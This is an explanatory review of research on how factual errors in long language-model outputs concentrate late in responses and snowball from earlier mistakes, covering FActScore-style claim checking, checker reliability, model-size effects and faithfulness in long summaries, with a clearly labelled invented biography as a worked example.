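# Position-dependent error rates and hallucination snowballing in long generations

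## What do position-dependent errors and snowballing mean, and how are they measured?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write fluent text that sometimes contains false statements, called hallucinations. The position effect is the tendency for these errors to be spread unevenly through a long response. For example, researchers who check a model-written biography statement by statement often find a larger share of false statements near the end than near the beginning. A model also sometimes defends a mistake with further false statements, including ones it would reject if a user asked about them separately. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) named this hallucination snowballing in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*.

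Both effects have to do with the way a model produces text. It writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and everything it has written so far. The software picks one token, appends it, and the next step begins. The probability of a whole response *y* to a prompt *x* is therefore a product over its tokens:

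$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

The model adds tokens to the context (everything to the right of the bar) and never deletes any, so a wrong date in the second sentence is still part of the input for the tenth. If the model later writes that it made a mistake, the context holds both the mistake and the correction. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with yes-or-no questions. Once a model has opened with a wrong "No", that word stays in the context, and any explanation consistent with it must also be wrong.

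### Splitting and checking a biography

Most measurements of accuracy in long text follow a procedure that Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FACTSCORE*, built around biographies, because a biography consists largely of statements that someone can look up. Suppose a user asks about Ilse Varga, an invented botanist, and a model writes:

> Ilse Varga (born 1921 in Szeged) was a Hungarian botanist. She studied in Vienna and specialised in mosses. She worked at a museum in Budapest, won the Linden Medal in 1964 and retired to Lisbon.

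The first step is to split the text into atomic claims, short statements that each carry one piece of information. Sentences are too coarse a unit because one sentence can mix correct and incorrect information, as Min and colleagues found in 40% of ChatGPT's sentences. The second step is to compare each claim with a chosen reference, which in this example is Varga's Wikipedia page, also invented.

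1. Varga's year of birth was 1921: supported.
2. Her birthplace was Szeged: supported.
3. She was Hungarian: supported.
4. She was a botanist: supported.
5. She studied in Vienna: unsupported (the page has Budapest).
6. She specialised in mosses: supported.
7. She worked at a museum in Budapest: supported.
8. She won the Linden Medal: supported.
9. She won it in 1964: unsupported (the page has 1971).
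10. She retired to Lisbon: unsupported (the page has nothing on her retirement).

Seven of the ten claims are supported, so the biography's factual precision is 70%. A claim is unsupported, and counts as an error, if the source contradicts it, as with claim 9, or does not mention it, as with claim 10.

To study position, researchers also record where each claim appears in the response. Claim 9 of 10 has a relative position of 0.9. A single biography has only one claim at that position, which is too few to estimate an error rate, so researchers pool claims from many responses, group them into bins by relative position and compute the share of unsupported claims in each bin. Min and colleagues plotted precision (the share of supported claims) by relative position, using human labels for biographies of 183 people, and found that it was lower towards the end. Relative position puts the last claim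 of a ten-claim biography in the same bin as the last claim of a forty-claim one, so this kind of curve does not show how many claims a model can write before its accuracy drops.

Another way to measure position-dependent errors is to put several factual requests into one prompt and track accuracy by their order. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) did this and found that accuracy fell by about 5% per position. The examiner sets the order, so the model can't start with the facts it knows best, though the examiner could still happen to ask for easier facts first.

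The formula behind FActScore, the measure that Min and colleagues introduced, is the same division as above. For a response *y* with a list of atomic claims *A<sub>y</sub>* and a reference *C*,

$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|} \sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[a \text{ is supported by } C]$$

where the bracketed term equals 1 for a supported claim and 0 for any other. A model's FActScore is the average of *f*(*y*) over the prompts that it answers; refusals drop out.

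The formula assumes that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the reference supports a given claim, that the reference does not contradict itself, and that every claim has equal weight. The last assumption is the most questionable. In *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) give the example of a long answer to the question of how many planets the solar system has. If it gets the number wrong and everything else right, it still scores high. When they falsified the most important claim in responses to 6,733 queries, FActScore fell by only about 5 to 7%.

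The formula also has no term for what a response leaves out, so a model can raise its score by writing less. Later measures correct this. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses VeriScore, with GPT-5 judging each claim. VeriScore keeps the same fraction for precision and combines it with a second term that grows with the number of supported claims, up to a target *K*.

In the original human labels, annotators could mark a claim "irrelevant", for instance because it elaborated on an earlier unsupported claim. If Varga's biography had gone on to describe the Vienna institute where she supposedly studied, those claims would fall under this label even if they were true of the institute. ChatGPT's published score of 58.3% can be reproduced only by keeping irrelevant claims in the denominator, where they count against the model. An elaboration always comes after the claim it elaborates on, so if the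 position curve follows the same convention, some of the late errors come from how irrelevant claims are counted.

### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

The local error rate is the chance that a claim at a given position is unsupported. Factual precision and the error count, which is the number of unsupported claims, describe the whole response. A reader who will act on every line cares about the chance that a response contains no errors.

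One of these can rise while another falls. Suppose the model had stopped after Varga's profession, or had continued for ten more claims, two of them unsupported.

| Biography ends after | Error rate in the newly added claims | Factual precision | Error count | Free of errors? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| claim 4 | 0% | 100% | 0 | yes |
| claim 10 | 50% | 70% | 3 | no |
| claim 20 | 20% | 75% | 5 | no |

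Between the second row and the third, precision improves while the error count rises from three to five, so the longest version is better than the middle one by precision but worse by error count. The error count can never fall as a text gets longer, so a rising count isn't evidence that the later claims are less reliable.

The chance of an error-free response also depends on how errors cluster. If ten biographies contain ten claims each and 30 of the 100 claims are unsupported, precision is 70% however the errors are distributed. But none of the biographies is error-free if each has three unsupported claims, whereas seven are error-free if all the unsupported claims are in the other three.

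OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) shows a mild version of this in a real evaluation. Its chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* reports both the share of incorrect claims and the share of responses with at least one major incorrect claim. OpenAI's o3 did slightly better than GPT-4o on the first measure (12.7% against 12.9%) but slightly worse on the second (22.0% against 20.6%). The gaps are small, and the second measure also depends on a judgement of severity.

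### A pattern and a cause

A position effect describes where errors occur, whatever their cause. For example, the effect is present if the local error rate is higher at relative position 0.9 than at 0.1. Min and colleagues suggested two explanations for the effect they found but tested neither: facts that come early in a biography, such as nationality and profession, appear more often in training data, and early errors may lead to later ones.

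Snowballing means that an earlier false statement caused the model to write a later one. Suppose Varga's biography had continued with the name of a Viennese professor who supervised her doctorate. The model could have invented this to support the false claim that she studied in Vienna, which would be snowballing, or it could be an independent error that would have appeared anyway. Under the test that Zhang and colleagues devised, the same model is asked in a fresh session, with none of the earlier text in the context, whether this professor supervised Varga. If the model answers no, the claim counts as snowballed, because lack of knowledge is a poor explanation for the original statement. If it answers yes, the claim does not count.

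Error propagation is a wider term than snowballing. It covers any case in which an earlier error makes a later one more likely, whether or not the model can recognise the later one as false. The direct way to test for it is to change an early claim from true to false, let the model continue, and compare the continuation with what it writes after the unaltered text. A position curve cannot replace this experiment, because errors could rise towards the end without any propagation, and snowballing could occur in the first two sentences of a response and leave the curve flat.

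### How reliable are the checkers?

Human checking cost Min and colleagues about $4 per biography, so most later studies use another language model instead. FActScore's automatic version retrieves passages from the subject's Wikipedia page and asks a model whether the claim is true or false. SAFE (Wei and colleagues, 2024) first rewrites each claim to stand alone, for example by replacing "the film" with its title. It then drops claims it classes as irrelevant to the question and runs several Google searches for each remaining claim. BAFE, introduced in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), checks each claim against Wikipedia first and runs a single Google search only for those that fail.

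Zhao and colleagues compared FActScore, SAFE and BAFE with human judgement on 786 claims from 18 model-written biographies. Three annotators with full internet access judged every claim, and the majority verdict was treated as the truth. The annotators were unanimous on 685 claims. FActScore agreed with the majority on 70% of claims, SAFE on 84% and BAFE on 89%. Because Zhao and colleagues designed BAFE and tested only a small number of responses, the five-point gap between BAFE and SAFE deserves less weight than the larger gap between FActScore and the other two.

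The 70% seems inconsistent with Min and colleagues' claim that their automatic score comes within 2% of the human one. This is partly because their annotators checked claims only against Wikipedia, so the human score has Wikipedia's gaps too. It is also because the 2% refers to the average over all claims, where a false claim that the checker passes cancels a true claim that it fails. A study of position can't rely on this cancelling. If the checker wrongly passes claims mostly early in a text and wrongly fails them mostly late, the measured change in error rate with position will be wrong even though the average is right.

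Agreement also varies with the subject matter. In a human check of scientific claims, *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026) found that VeriScore matched the annotators 69% of the time, with a kappa of 0.27 (kappa corrects for chance agreement, and 1 is perfect). Even these figures may be too high, because the annotators worked mainly from search results that VeriScore had retrieved. Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, tested five automatic checkers on 11 datasets and found them inconsistent with one another. Rankings are more consistent than absolute scores. Lage and Ostermann (2025), in *OpenFActScore*, rebuilt FActScore with openly available models and got 50% for GPT-4, compared with 73% and 60% from the two original versions. Across ten models, however, their scores correlated with the originals at above 0.99.

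The most troublesome weakness for measuring the position effect is that a checker can count obscure true facts as errors. Biographies tend to open with facts that any reference contains and move on to details that many references leave out. Claim 10, that Varga retired to Lisbon, could be true and reported in a local newspaper but missing from her Wikipedia page. Checked against the page alone, the biography would have an error rate of one in five in its first half and two in five in its second. Checked against the newspaper as well, the rate would be one in five in both halves, so accuracy would no longer decline. Zhao and colleagues give a real case in which a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty correctly named the director of the film *The Devil's Advocate*. FActScore counted this as an error because the information is on the film's page and not on the actor's.

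There is only a rough estimate of how often true claims are counted as errors. Min and colleagues took 30 claims about little-known people that Wikipedia did not support, searched the whole web for them, and found that three were true. At that rate, most late errors would still be errors, but the sample is tiny and has no breakdown by position. Checkers can also distort the curve when they split a response into claims. *VeriFastScore* (2025) examined cases by hand and found that the checker of the same name, a faster relative of VeriScore, left out some claims in about 29% of them. In half of those, it had extracted claims only from the last few sentences of the response.

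In *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) avoided the need for a fallible checker. They gave more than 50 models tasks with one exact long answer, such as multiplying matrices or writing out the complement of a DNA sequence, and graded every element by string matching. Accuracy was still higher early in the output than late. These tasks involve little recall of facts, so they cannot show how much of the decline in biographies is real. The grading can also make later output look less accurate than it is, because it compares elements strictly by their place in the sequence, and a model that skips one element can have everything after it marked wrong. When Amit and colleagues tried a more flexible alignment, the results changed on certain tasks.

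## Are facts stated later in a response less accurate, and do larger models fix it?

Most studies of closed-book generation, in which a model writes from what it learned in training, have found that later claims are wrong more often than earlier ones. Larger models usually make fewer errors at both the start and the end of a response, but their accuracy still falls as the response goes on. The detailed evidence comes mainly from biographies and similar encyclopedic prompts.

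### Biographies checked by people

Min and colleagues paid people to check biographies written by three systems, and all three systems did markedly worse in the later part of a biography. InstructGPT and ChatGPT wrote from memory, while PerplexityAI could search the web. Overall precision was 42.5% for InstructGPT, 58.3% for ChatGPT and 71.5% for PerplexityAI.

Some of this could come from counting "irrelevant" claims as errors. The breakdown for ChatGPT is 50.0% supported, 27.5% unsupported, 8.3% irrelevant and 14.2% refusals. The published score leaves out only the refusals, which gives 50.0 / 85.8 = 58.3%. Leaving out the irrelevant claims too would raise it to 50.0 / 77.5 = 64.5%. ChatGPT rarely wrote irrelevant claims except to elaborate on an earlier false one, so close to a tenth of its claims (8.3 / 85.8) were such elaborations.

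Tu, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Factuality in Long-Form Text Generation*, reanalysed the same labels and computed separate shares of supported, unsupported and irrelevant claims for each sentence. They defined a sentence's position as its number divided by the total number of sentences, so the third sentence of six is at 50%. They then grouped the sentences into five bands, each covering a fifth of the biography, and averaged the shares within each band. ChatGPT's share of unsupported claims still rose in later sentences, so irrelevant claims can't explain the whole decline.

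### Six later models, two with nearly flat curves

Tu and colleagues then tested GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 70B, Mixtral 8x7B and Mistral Large. They asked each model for biographies of 500 people, discarded the refusals, drew 100 of the remaining biographies at random and ran FActScore's automatic checker on them. The checker is unreliable on single claims, but on biographies that already had human labels, it showed nearly the same trend in the biographies' precision across the five bands as the human labels did. This comparison can't rule out a bias that the checker and the annotators share, such as rejecting true claims that Wikipedia leaves out.

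Precision was typically highest at the start of a response and lower later on, but in Mixtral and Mistral Large it barely changed from band to band. Tu and colleagues note that the number of unsupported claims still rose considerably in these two models, which they take as a sign that measuring precision alone misses part of the problem.

The higher error count does not mean the later claims were less reliable. If precision stays level while the number of errors rises, the total number of claims must be rising too. Later sentences may contain more claims. If Tu and colleagues' counts are totals for each band, the way they defined the bands may also contribute. In an eight-sentence biography, about ChatGPT's average length, the first band contains only the first sentence, at 12.5%, because the second is at 25%. The last band contains two sentences, at 87.5% and 100%.

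Refusals may explain the two flat curves. Mixtral refused 0.4% of the requests and Mistral Large 5%, compared with 30% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 42% for Claude 3 Opus. A model that almost never refuses will write about people it has almost no information about, and these biographies can be wrong from the first sentence, which leaves little room for accuracy to decline. The curves for Gemini and Claude cover only the people these models wrote about, who were probably the better-known ones. Nobody has tested this explanation, for instance by comparing all six models on the same set of people.

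### Where a biography turns from right to wrong

An average over many biographies can fall smoothly even if each biography changes abruptly at some point. Spataru, Hambro and colleagues (2024), in *Know When To Stop*, therefore looked for the turning point in each text. Their semantic drift score measures how cleanly a single split divides a text into a correct first part and an incorrect second part. For a text with *N* claims,

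$$SD = \max_k \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{supported claims among the first } k}{k} + \frac{\text{unsupported claims among the last } N-k}{N-k}\right)$$

The drift point is the *k* that gives the highest value. In the invented biography of Ilse Varga, claims 5, 9 and 10 of the ten were unsupported. A split after claim 4 has only supported claims before it (1.0) and three unsupported claims out of six after it (0.5), so its value is 0.75. A split after claim 8 has seven supported claims out of eight before it (0.875) and two unsupported claims out of two after it (1.0), so its value is 0.94. No other split has a higher value, so the biography's drift score is 0.94 and its drift point comes after claim 8.

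Llama 2 70B, a model from Meta, averaged 0.78 on biographies of 500 people, which is weak evidence of drift. Spataru and colleagues call this score very high because they expect a text with no clear separation to score around 0.5. That baseline is too low because the score takes the best of all possible splits, and even a random order of claims will usually offer a good one. Suppose a biography has 47 claims, of which 21 are supported, which is close to Llama 2 70B's typical length and precision. If the first claim is correct, the split right after it has a value of (1 + 26/46) / 2 = 0.78, whatever the order of the other 46 claims. Biographies often open with a safe claim, such as the person's profession.

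Spataru and colleagues report that requiring a minimum number of claims on each side of the split, to prevent splits too close to either end, changed the scores only slightly. With a minimum of three, though, three correct claims at the start would still give a score of 0.80 in the same example.

Their shuffle test is better evidence. They took the biographies with a score of at least 0.75, about 40% of the total, and shuffled the labels of each one 1,000 times. On average, the probability that a shuffled version scored as high as the original was below 0.02. Selecting high-scoring biographies before running the test favours low probabilities, but it can't account for a figure this low. If the order of errors were random in every biography, even the 40% with the lowest probabilities would average about 0.2. So the order of correct and incorrect claims was very unlikely to be chance in about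 40% of Llama 2 70B's biographies. The test doesn't show whether the order was random in the other 60%.

When there was a drift point, it often came early, falling within the first 10% of claims in 37% of the biographies. Only 34 biographies had ten or more correct claims before the first error. At the start of one biography, the model gave the subject's profession correctly and then invented a career for him. In another, it got stuck in a loop and described Queen Suthida of Thailand as a former actress, a former model, a former Miss Universe and a former Miss World. Loops like this are a failure of text generation more than of knowledge, but they also add errors to the end of a text.

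Spataru and colleagues compared Llama 2 models with 7 billion, 13 billion and 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns during training). Precision rose with size, from 35% to 39% to 45%, but the drift score hardly changed (0.76, 0.77 and 0.78). GPT-4 had a precision of 54% and a drift score of 0.78. Spataru and colleagues conclude that drift is high regardless of scale. Given the high baseline, the similar scores could also mean that the average is not sensitive enough to show differences between these models.

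### Do larger models decline more?

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) opens with the claim "Bigger language models are less reliable" and has the most detailed figures on position and model size. It covers eleven models from three families (Qwen3, OLMo 3 and Llama 3), with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The models wrote biographies of 64 people, answered LongFact++ prompts on 401 topics, and described 48 subjects from WildHallucinations, a collection drawn from real conversations with chatbots. Anthropic's Claude extracted the claims and checked them, using web search for the biographies and LongFact++ and a fixed set of web pages about each subject for WildHallucinations.

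Chakrabarti fitted a regression to the individual claims. Written in terms of errors, with *t* as a claim's relative position (0 for the first claim and 1 for the last) and *r* as the response it belongs to, the equation is

$$\log \frac{P(\text{unsupported})}{P(\text{supported})} = a + b\,t + u_r$$

The fraction on the left is the odds of an error, so an error rate of 25% corresponds to odds of one to three. *a* sets the level at the start of a response, and *b* sets how much the odds change by the end. The term *u<sub>r</sub>* is a separate adjustment for each response, higher for subjects the model gets wrong throughout. Without it, differences between subjects could distort the estimated effect of position.

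For each model, Chakrabarti reports the error rate at the first claim and the relative rise from the first claim to the last. On LongFact++, Qwen3-32B starts with an error rate of 11.1% and has a relative rise of 152.8%, so its final error rate is 11.1% × 2.528, or about 28%. The slopes in the paper's appendix give the same result. For this model, *b* is 1.14, which multiplies the odds of an error by 3.1. The odds therefore rise from 0.125 to 0.39, which is also an error rate of 28%.

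The next table does this conversion for all six Qwen3 models on LongFact++. The last three columns are arithmetic from Chakrabarti's figures.

| Model | Error rate at first claim | Relative rise | Error rate at last claim | Rise in percentage points | Odds of an error multiply by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.0% | 13.9% | 72% | 9 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 38.3% | 48.5% | 57% | 19 | 2.1 |
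| Qwen3-4B | 26.5% | 86.6% | 49% | 23 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 21.2% | 96.6% | 42% | 20 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 18.7% | 82.1% | 34% | 15 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 11.1% | 152.8% | 28% | 17 | 3.1 |

The relative rise in the error rate is eleven times as large for the biggest model as for the smallest, which is what Chakrabarti means by worse reliability. But the biggest model has the lowest error rate at both the first and last claims. Under this regression, a model that is better at both ends is also better at every point in between, so switching to a larger model would reduce errors throughout the response. From 4 billion parameters upwards, neither the rise in percentage points nor the change in odds has a clear trend.

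The relative rise grows so much because it is the increase divided by the starting error rate. A model that starts with mostly false claims has little room to get worse. The paper's figure of a 39-fold growth in degradation comes from comparing Qwen3-1.7B with Qwen3-32B on biographies, where the relative rises are 5.8% and 229.6%. Qwen3-1.7B starts with an error rate of 90.1%, so its relative rise could not have exceeded 11% even if every final claim had been false. Qwen3-32B starts at 13.8%, so its limit would have been 625%.

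The relative rise is still useful to someone who judges a response by its opening. About one in nine of the first claims in Qwen3-32B's responses are wrong, and a reader who checked only those might not expect more than one in four to be wrong at the end. The opening is a better guide to the rest with Qwen3-0.6B, because its error rate is already high at the start.

Applying the same conversion to the smallest and largest model of each family shows how much the result depends on the prompts. In each cell, the first claim's error rate comes from the paper and the last claim's is calculated.

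| Model | Biographies | LongFact++ | WildHallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 97% → 99% | 63% → 72% | 89% → 92% |
| Qwen3-32B | 14% → 45% | 11% → 28% | 45% → 85% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 44% → 72% | 32% → 45% | 63% → 91% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 28% → 35% | 14% → 32% | 51% → 77% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 69% → 94% | 51% → 64% | 76% → 96% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10% → 29% | 26% → 46% | 45% → 87% |

The larger model has a lower final error rate in all nine comparisons. On biographies, the larger OLMo model even has a smaller relative rise than the smaller one (24.5% against 62.9%), though the 24.5% estimate is so uncertain that the true rise could be zero.

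WildHallucinations provides the strongest support for Chakrabarti's view. From the smallest to the largest Qwen3 model, the error rate at the start of a response halves, while the rate at the end falls only from about 92% to 85%. The rates don't change steadily with model size (Qwen3-14B ends at about 70%), which is expected with only 48 subjects. Chakrabarti also excluded subjects on which models were almost always right or almost always wrong, so these rates are not typical of chatbot use. The checker used a fixed set of pages, so it may have counted obscure true claims as errors, mostly late in a response. This is less of a concern for LongFact++, where the checker could search the web and accuracy still declined later in responses.

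Larger models do not always make fewer errors at the end of a biography. The regression estimates a final error rate of about 36% for Qwen3-14B and about 45% for Qwen3-32B. A simpler straight-line fit in the appendix gives 37% and 43%. However, the intervals around the estimates overlap, and with 64 biographies of about eight claims each, the difference could be noise.

The exact figures warrant caution for two reasons. First, no person checked Claude's verdicts, which Chakrabarti notes matter most for early claims. If Qwen3-32B's true starting error rate on LongFact++ were 14% instead of 11%, with the same final rate, its relative rise would drop from 153% to about 100%. Second, Chakrabarti measured the effect of position at a temperature of 1.0, where the software samples each token with the probability the model gives it. The decline in accuracy could differ at the lower temperatures many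 applications use, which favour the most likely tokens. Chakrabarti varied the temperature in a related analysis of whether one false claim makes the next claim more likely to be false, but not for the position curves.

### What relative position hides

The number of claims per response varies between studies, so the eighth claim can be near the end of a response in one study and near the start in another. The Qwen3 models in Chakrabarti's experiment wrote between 4.5 and 8.3 claims per biography on average, whereas GPT-4 wrote 61 in the tests by Tu and colleagues. Part of this gap probably comes from how finely each checker splits a text.

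Counting claims from the start instead would introduce another distortion. Suppose a model writes 40 claims about a famous person, with an error rate of 10% in the first half and 20% in the second. It also writes ten claims about an obscure person, 60% of them wrong. Averaged over the two biographies, the error rate is 35% in the first ten claims. It is 20% in claims 21 to 40, because only the famous person's biography is that long. Accuracy would seem to improve later in the response, although it doesn't improve within either biography. Differences between subjects can be this large. In the human-checked data, ChatGPT's precision fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure. Using relative position avoids the problem because every biography with enough sentences to fill all the bands contributes to every part of the curve.

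Comparing only responses of similar length would reduce both problems. Tu et al. and Chakrabarti pooled short and long responses, so their results don't show whether accuracy falls the same way in both.

Relative position also doesn't account for differences in how hard the facts are. If biographies open with the easy facts, as Min and colleagues suggested, later claims are harder, and the curve could fall even if position had no effect on accuracy. The decline is not limited to biographies, since LongFact++ has prompts on many topics besides people, but an answer on any topic may start with widely known facts.

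The model's choice of order is unlikely to explain all of the decline, because accuracy also fell in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, where the prompt fixed the order. Accuracy also did not recover at the end, although it often does when a model has to find information in a long input.

### Evidence from newer models

Nobody appears to have published a closed-book position curve for a leading model released in 2026. Chakrabarti's paper is recent, but it tested models that are small by current standards and ran them without the reasoning step that newer systems often use before answering. Studies that include stronger models measured something slightly different.

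Amit and colleagues tested models including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro on tasks with one exact answer. They altered parts of the output to separate the effect of earlier mistakes from the effect of length, and found that the loss from length alone was bounded. This is mildly encouraging for long outputs, but not for factual recall, which these tasks hardly involve.

*HalluWorld* (2026) tested models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 as agents working in a computer terminal. It inserted test questions after different numbers of commands and measured how often the models hallucinated. For most types of question, the rate stayed stable or rose slightly as commands accumulated. It rose most for questions that the benchmark calls uncertainty probes. An agent's context consists largely of commands and their output, so this tests long working sessions more than long factual texts.

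In conversations, *HalluHard* (2026) found that hallucination rates rose over successive turns in tasks that require citations but fell in coding. Within the GPT-5 family, larger models hallucinated less in every domain, and GPT-5.2 did substantially better than GPT-5. Opus had the lowest rate among the Claude 4.5 models. These overall rates fit the finding that scale reduces errors, but they don't show whether the newest models lose less accuracy between the first and last claims of a long answer.

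## Does the decline persist when the model has a source to work from?

Later statements are usually less reliable even when the model is working from a document or an image. In a test of long summaries, three out of four models did worst at the end. Models that describe photographs tend to name objects that aren't in the picture late in their descriptions.

These tests are useful because the model doesn't have to rely on its memory. A model may not have learned in training where Ilse Varga studied, but it can copy the answer if her Wikipedia page is in its context. If late errors came only from gaps in memory, a source should remove most of those errors.

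Summaries and image descriptions also avoid the problem of obscure true claims missing from the reference. A summary should contain only what is in the document, so an addition is a faithfulness error even if it is true.

A model with a source can still fall back on what it learned in training if it keeps writing after it has used up what the source offers.

### Biographies with retrieved text

Tu and colleagues repeated their biography test on GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro with retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of texts and puts relevant passages into the model's context. The collection was the April 2023 version of English Wikipedia, split into passages of up to 256 tokens.

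Both models made considerably fewer unsupported claims, but the number still rose towards the end. Tu and colleagues describe this as a remaining decline in factuality, but their chart shows error counts, which can rise while precision stays level. PerplexityAI's results are stronger evidence, because its precision fell late in the human-checked biographies even though it had access to the web.

Gemini seems to have used the passages. Tu and colleagues turned its claims into questions with proposed answers and asked Gemini, without the passages, whether each answer was right. It accepted a much smaller share of the supported claims from biographies written with retrieval than from those written without it. Tu and colleagues suggest that Gemini had no prior knowledge of these facts and so marked them wrong.

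They think error propagation probably caused the remaining rise, but they did not test this. The model may also have run out of passages to use. Retrieval supplies only selected passages about a person, and a model that has used them all must either stop or write from memory. Sorting the late errors into claims that contradict the passages and claims that go beyond them would help distinguish the two explanations.

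### Summaries of long documents

Summaries are a cleaner test, because the model has the whole document and should add nothing to it. In *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) had four models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and GPT-4o mini) summarise Wikipedia articles of about 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. Llama also summarised documents from two datasets of scientific papers and one of government reports.

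For each input length, Yang and colleagues asked for short summaries of 100 to 200 words and long ones of up to 30% of the document's length. The long summaries often fell well short of the requested length. For documents of 7,000 tokens, the prompt asked for 1,400 to 1,750 words, but the four models averaged between 751 and 925. Yang and colleagues excluded from the results any outputs that broke down into repeated sentences or whole paragraphs.

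To score a summary, the study used Llama 3.1 8B to split each sentence into atomic claims. A second model, trained to judge whether one text follows from another, compared each claim with each piece of the document and scored each comparison from 0 to 1. The highest result became the claim's score. These scores differ from factual precision, so an average of 0.6 does not mean that 60% of the claims had support.

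Yang and colleagues then divided each summary into five equal parts and averaged the scores within each part. Their sensitivity measure is the mean of the first four parts minus the last, which their tables give in hundredths:

$$\text{sensitivity} = 100 \times \left(\frac{F_1 + F_2 + F_3 + F_4}{4} - F_5\right)$$

*F*<sub>1</sub> to *F*<sub>5</sub> are the average scores of the five parts, and a positive result means the end is less faithful than the rest. In one row, for long summaries of 8,000-token articles, the scores are 0.76, 0.70, 0.72, 0.69 and 0.61. The first four average 0.718, so the sensitivity is 10.8.

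This row probably describes GPT-4o mini, although Yang and colleagues attribute it to Llama in the main text. In an appendix, they list the same row, and the seven for shorter inputs, under GPT-4o mini, and show Llama's score falling only from 0.74 to 0.67. A second appendix table supports this attribution, since it has the same figures for Llama.

The next table shows averages over the eight input lengths, calculated here from the Wikipedia figures in Yang and colleagues' appendix.

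| Model | Part 1 | Part 2 | Part 3 | Part 4 | Part 5 | Sensitivity, long summaries | Sensitivity, short summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 8.3 | 6.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 7.2 | 5.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 8.4 | 9.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.7 | 4.8 |

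(The five parts are those of the long summaries.)

Mistral shows no consistent decline in long summaries. Its sensitivity is zero or negative at six of the eight input lengths. The other three models are all less accurate at the end of their summaries than at the start. GPT-4o mini loses accuracy steadily throughout, whereas Llama stays level for the first four parts and then drops. A gradual build-up of errors would explain GPT-4o mini's decline better than Llama's, which suggests that something is different about the way Llama's summaries end.

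Llama's faithfulness also tended to decline on the other datasets. The last part of its output scored lowest or joint lowest in 27 of the 32 combinations of dataset and input length. But on the scientific papers and government reports, the opening also scored lower on average than the part after it, so faithfulness rose before it fell.

Yang and colleagues state that the effect is more severe in long summaries. Their sensitivity measure shows this for Llama and Qwen but not for GPT-4o mini or Mistral. The last part of a GPT-4o mini summary scores lower in long summaries than in short ones (0.62 against 0.68), but so do the earlier parts.

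### Is the drop a normal feature of summaries?

A summary usually puts the main points first, so its later sentences might be harder to get right whoever writes them. To test this, Yang and colleagues compared human and Llama summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles of around 2,000 tokens. The human summaries became less faithful in the middle but recovered towards the end, whereas Llama's faithfulness scores fell below 0.6 in the final stretch. Yang and colleagues conclude that the nature of summarising can't be the only cause of the decline.

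The comparison doesn't rule out that the scoring method gives low scores to reasonable conclusions. The method compares each claim with one piece of the document at a time. Chatbots often close with a general remark, such as "Overall, Varga's work shaped the study of mosses in Hungary", which can be a fair reading of the whole document without following from any single piece. The human summaries in this dataset are short highlights of news stories and seldom end with such remarks. Low scores for closing remarks would also fit the shape of Llama's curve, but nobody has tested this explanation.

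Yang and colleagues also used GPT-4 to check Llama's long summaries sentence by sentence, and it rated them 79% to 87% faithful overall, depending on input length. They didn't break these results down by position, so the evidence for a late drop comes from only one automatic scoring method.

### Does the model stop attending to the source?

Yang and colleagues suggest that a model draws less on the document as its own text grows. When a model computes the next token, a mechanism called attention gives each earlier token a weight, and tokens with larger weights contribute more. The weights add up to one, so the more weight the summary's tokens receive, the less is left for the document. At the start of a summary, almost all of the context is the document, but by the end it may also contain a thousand tokens of summary.

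The idea comes from research on models that describe images, which linked late hallucinations to a shift of attention from the image to the text already written. To look for a similar shift in summaries, Yang and colleagues divided the document and the summary into blocks of 100 tokens. They averaged the attention weights between each block and the first, middle and last sentences of the summary.

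In Llama, the weights for the last sentence were nearly four times as high as those for the other two, while in Mistral all three sentences had similar weights. Yang and colleagues also report that in most of the models, but not in Mistral, attention became more concentrated on the generated text as summaries grew longer. Since Mistral is also the model whose long summaries don't show the decline, they argue that attention to its own output makes a model more likely to hallucinate.

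This is a correlation across four models with one exception, and Mistral differs from the others in many ways besides attention, such as having different training data and writing long summaries that were more faithful overall. Any of these differences would fit the pattern equally well.

Mistral's short summaries are also hard to explain by attention. Their last part scored lowest at seven of the eight input lengths. If attention explains the decline, Mistral's attention should shift to its own text in short summaries but not in long ones, even though long summaries contain far more of that text. Yang and colleagues compared the attention patterns only with the results for long summaries.

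The kind of sentence the model is writing could also explain both the high attention to its own text and the low score. If the last sentence sums up what the model has already written, the model would likely attend more to its earlier sentences.

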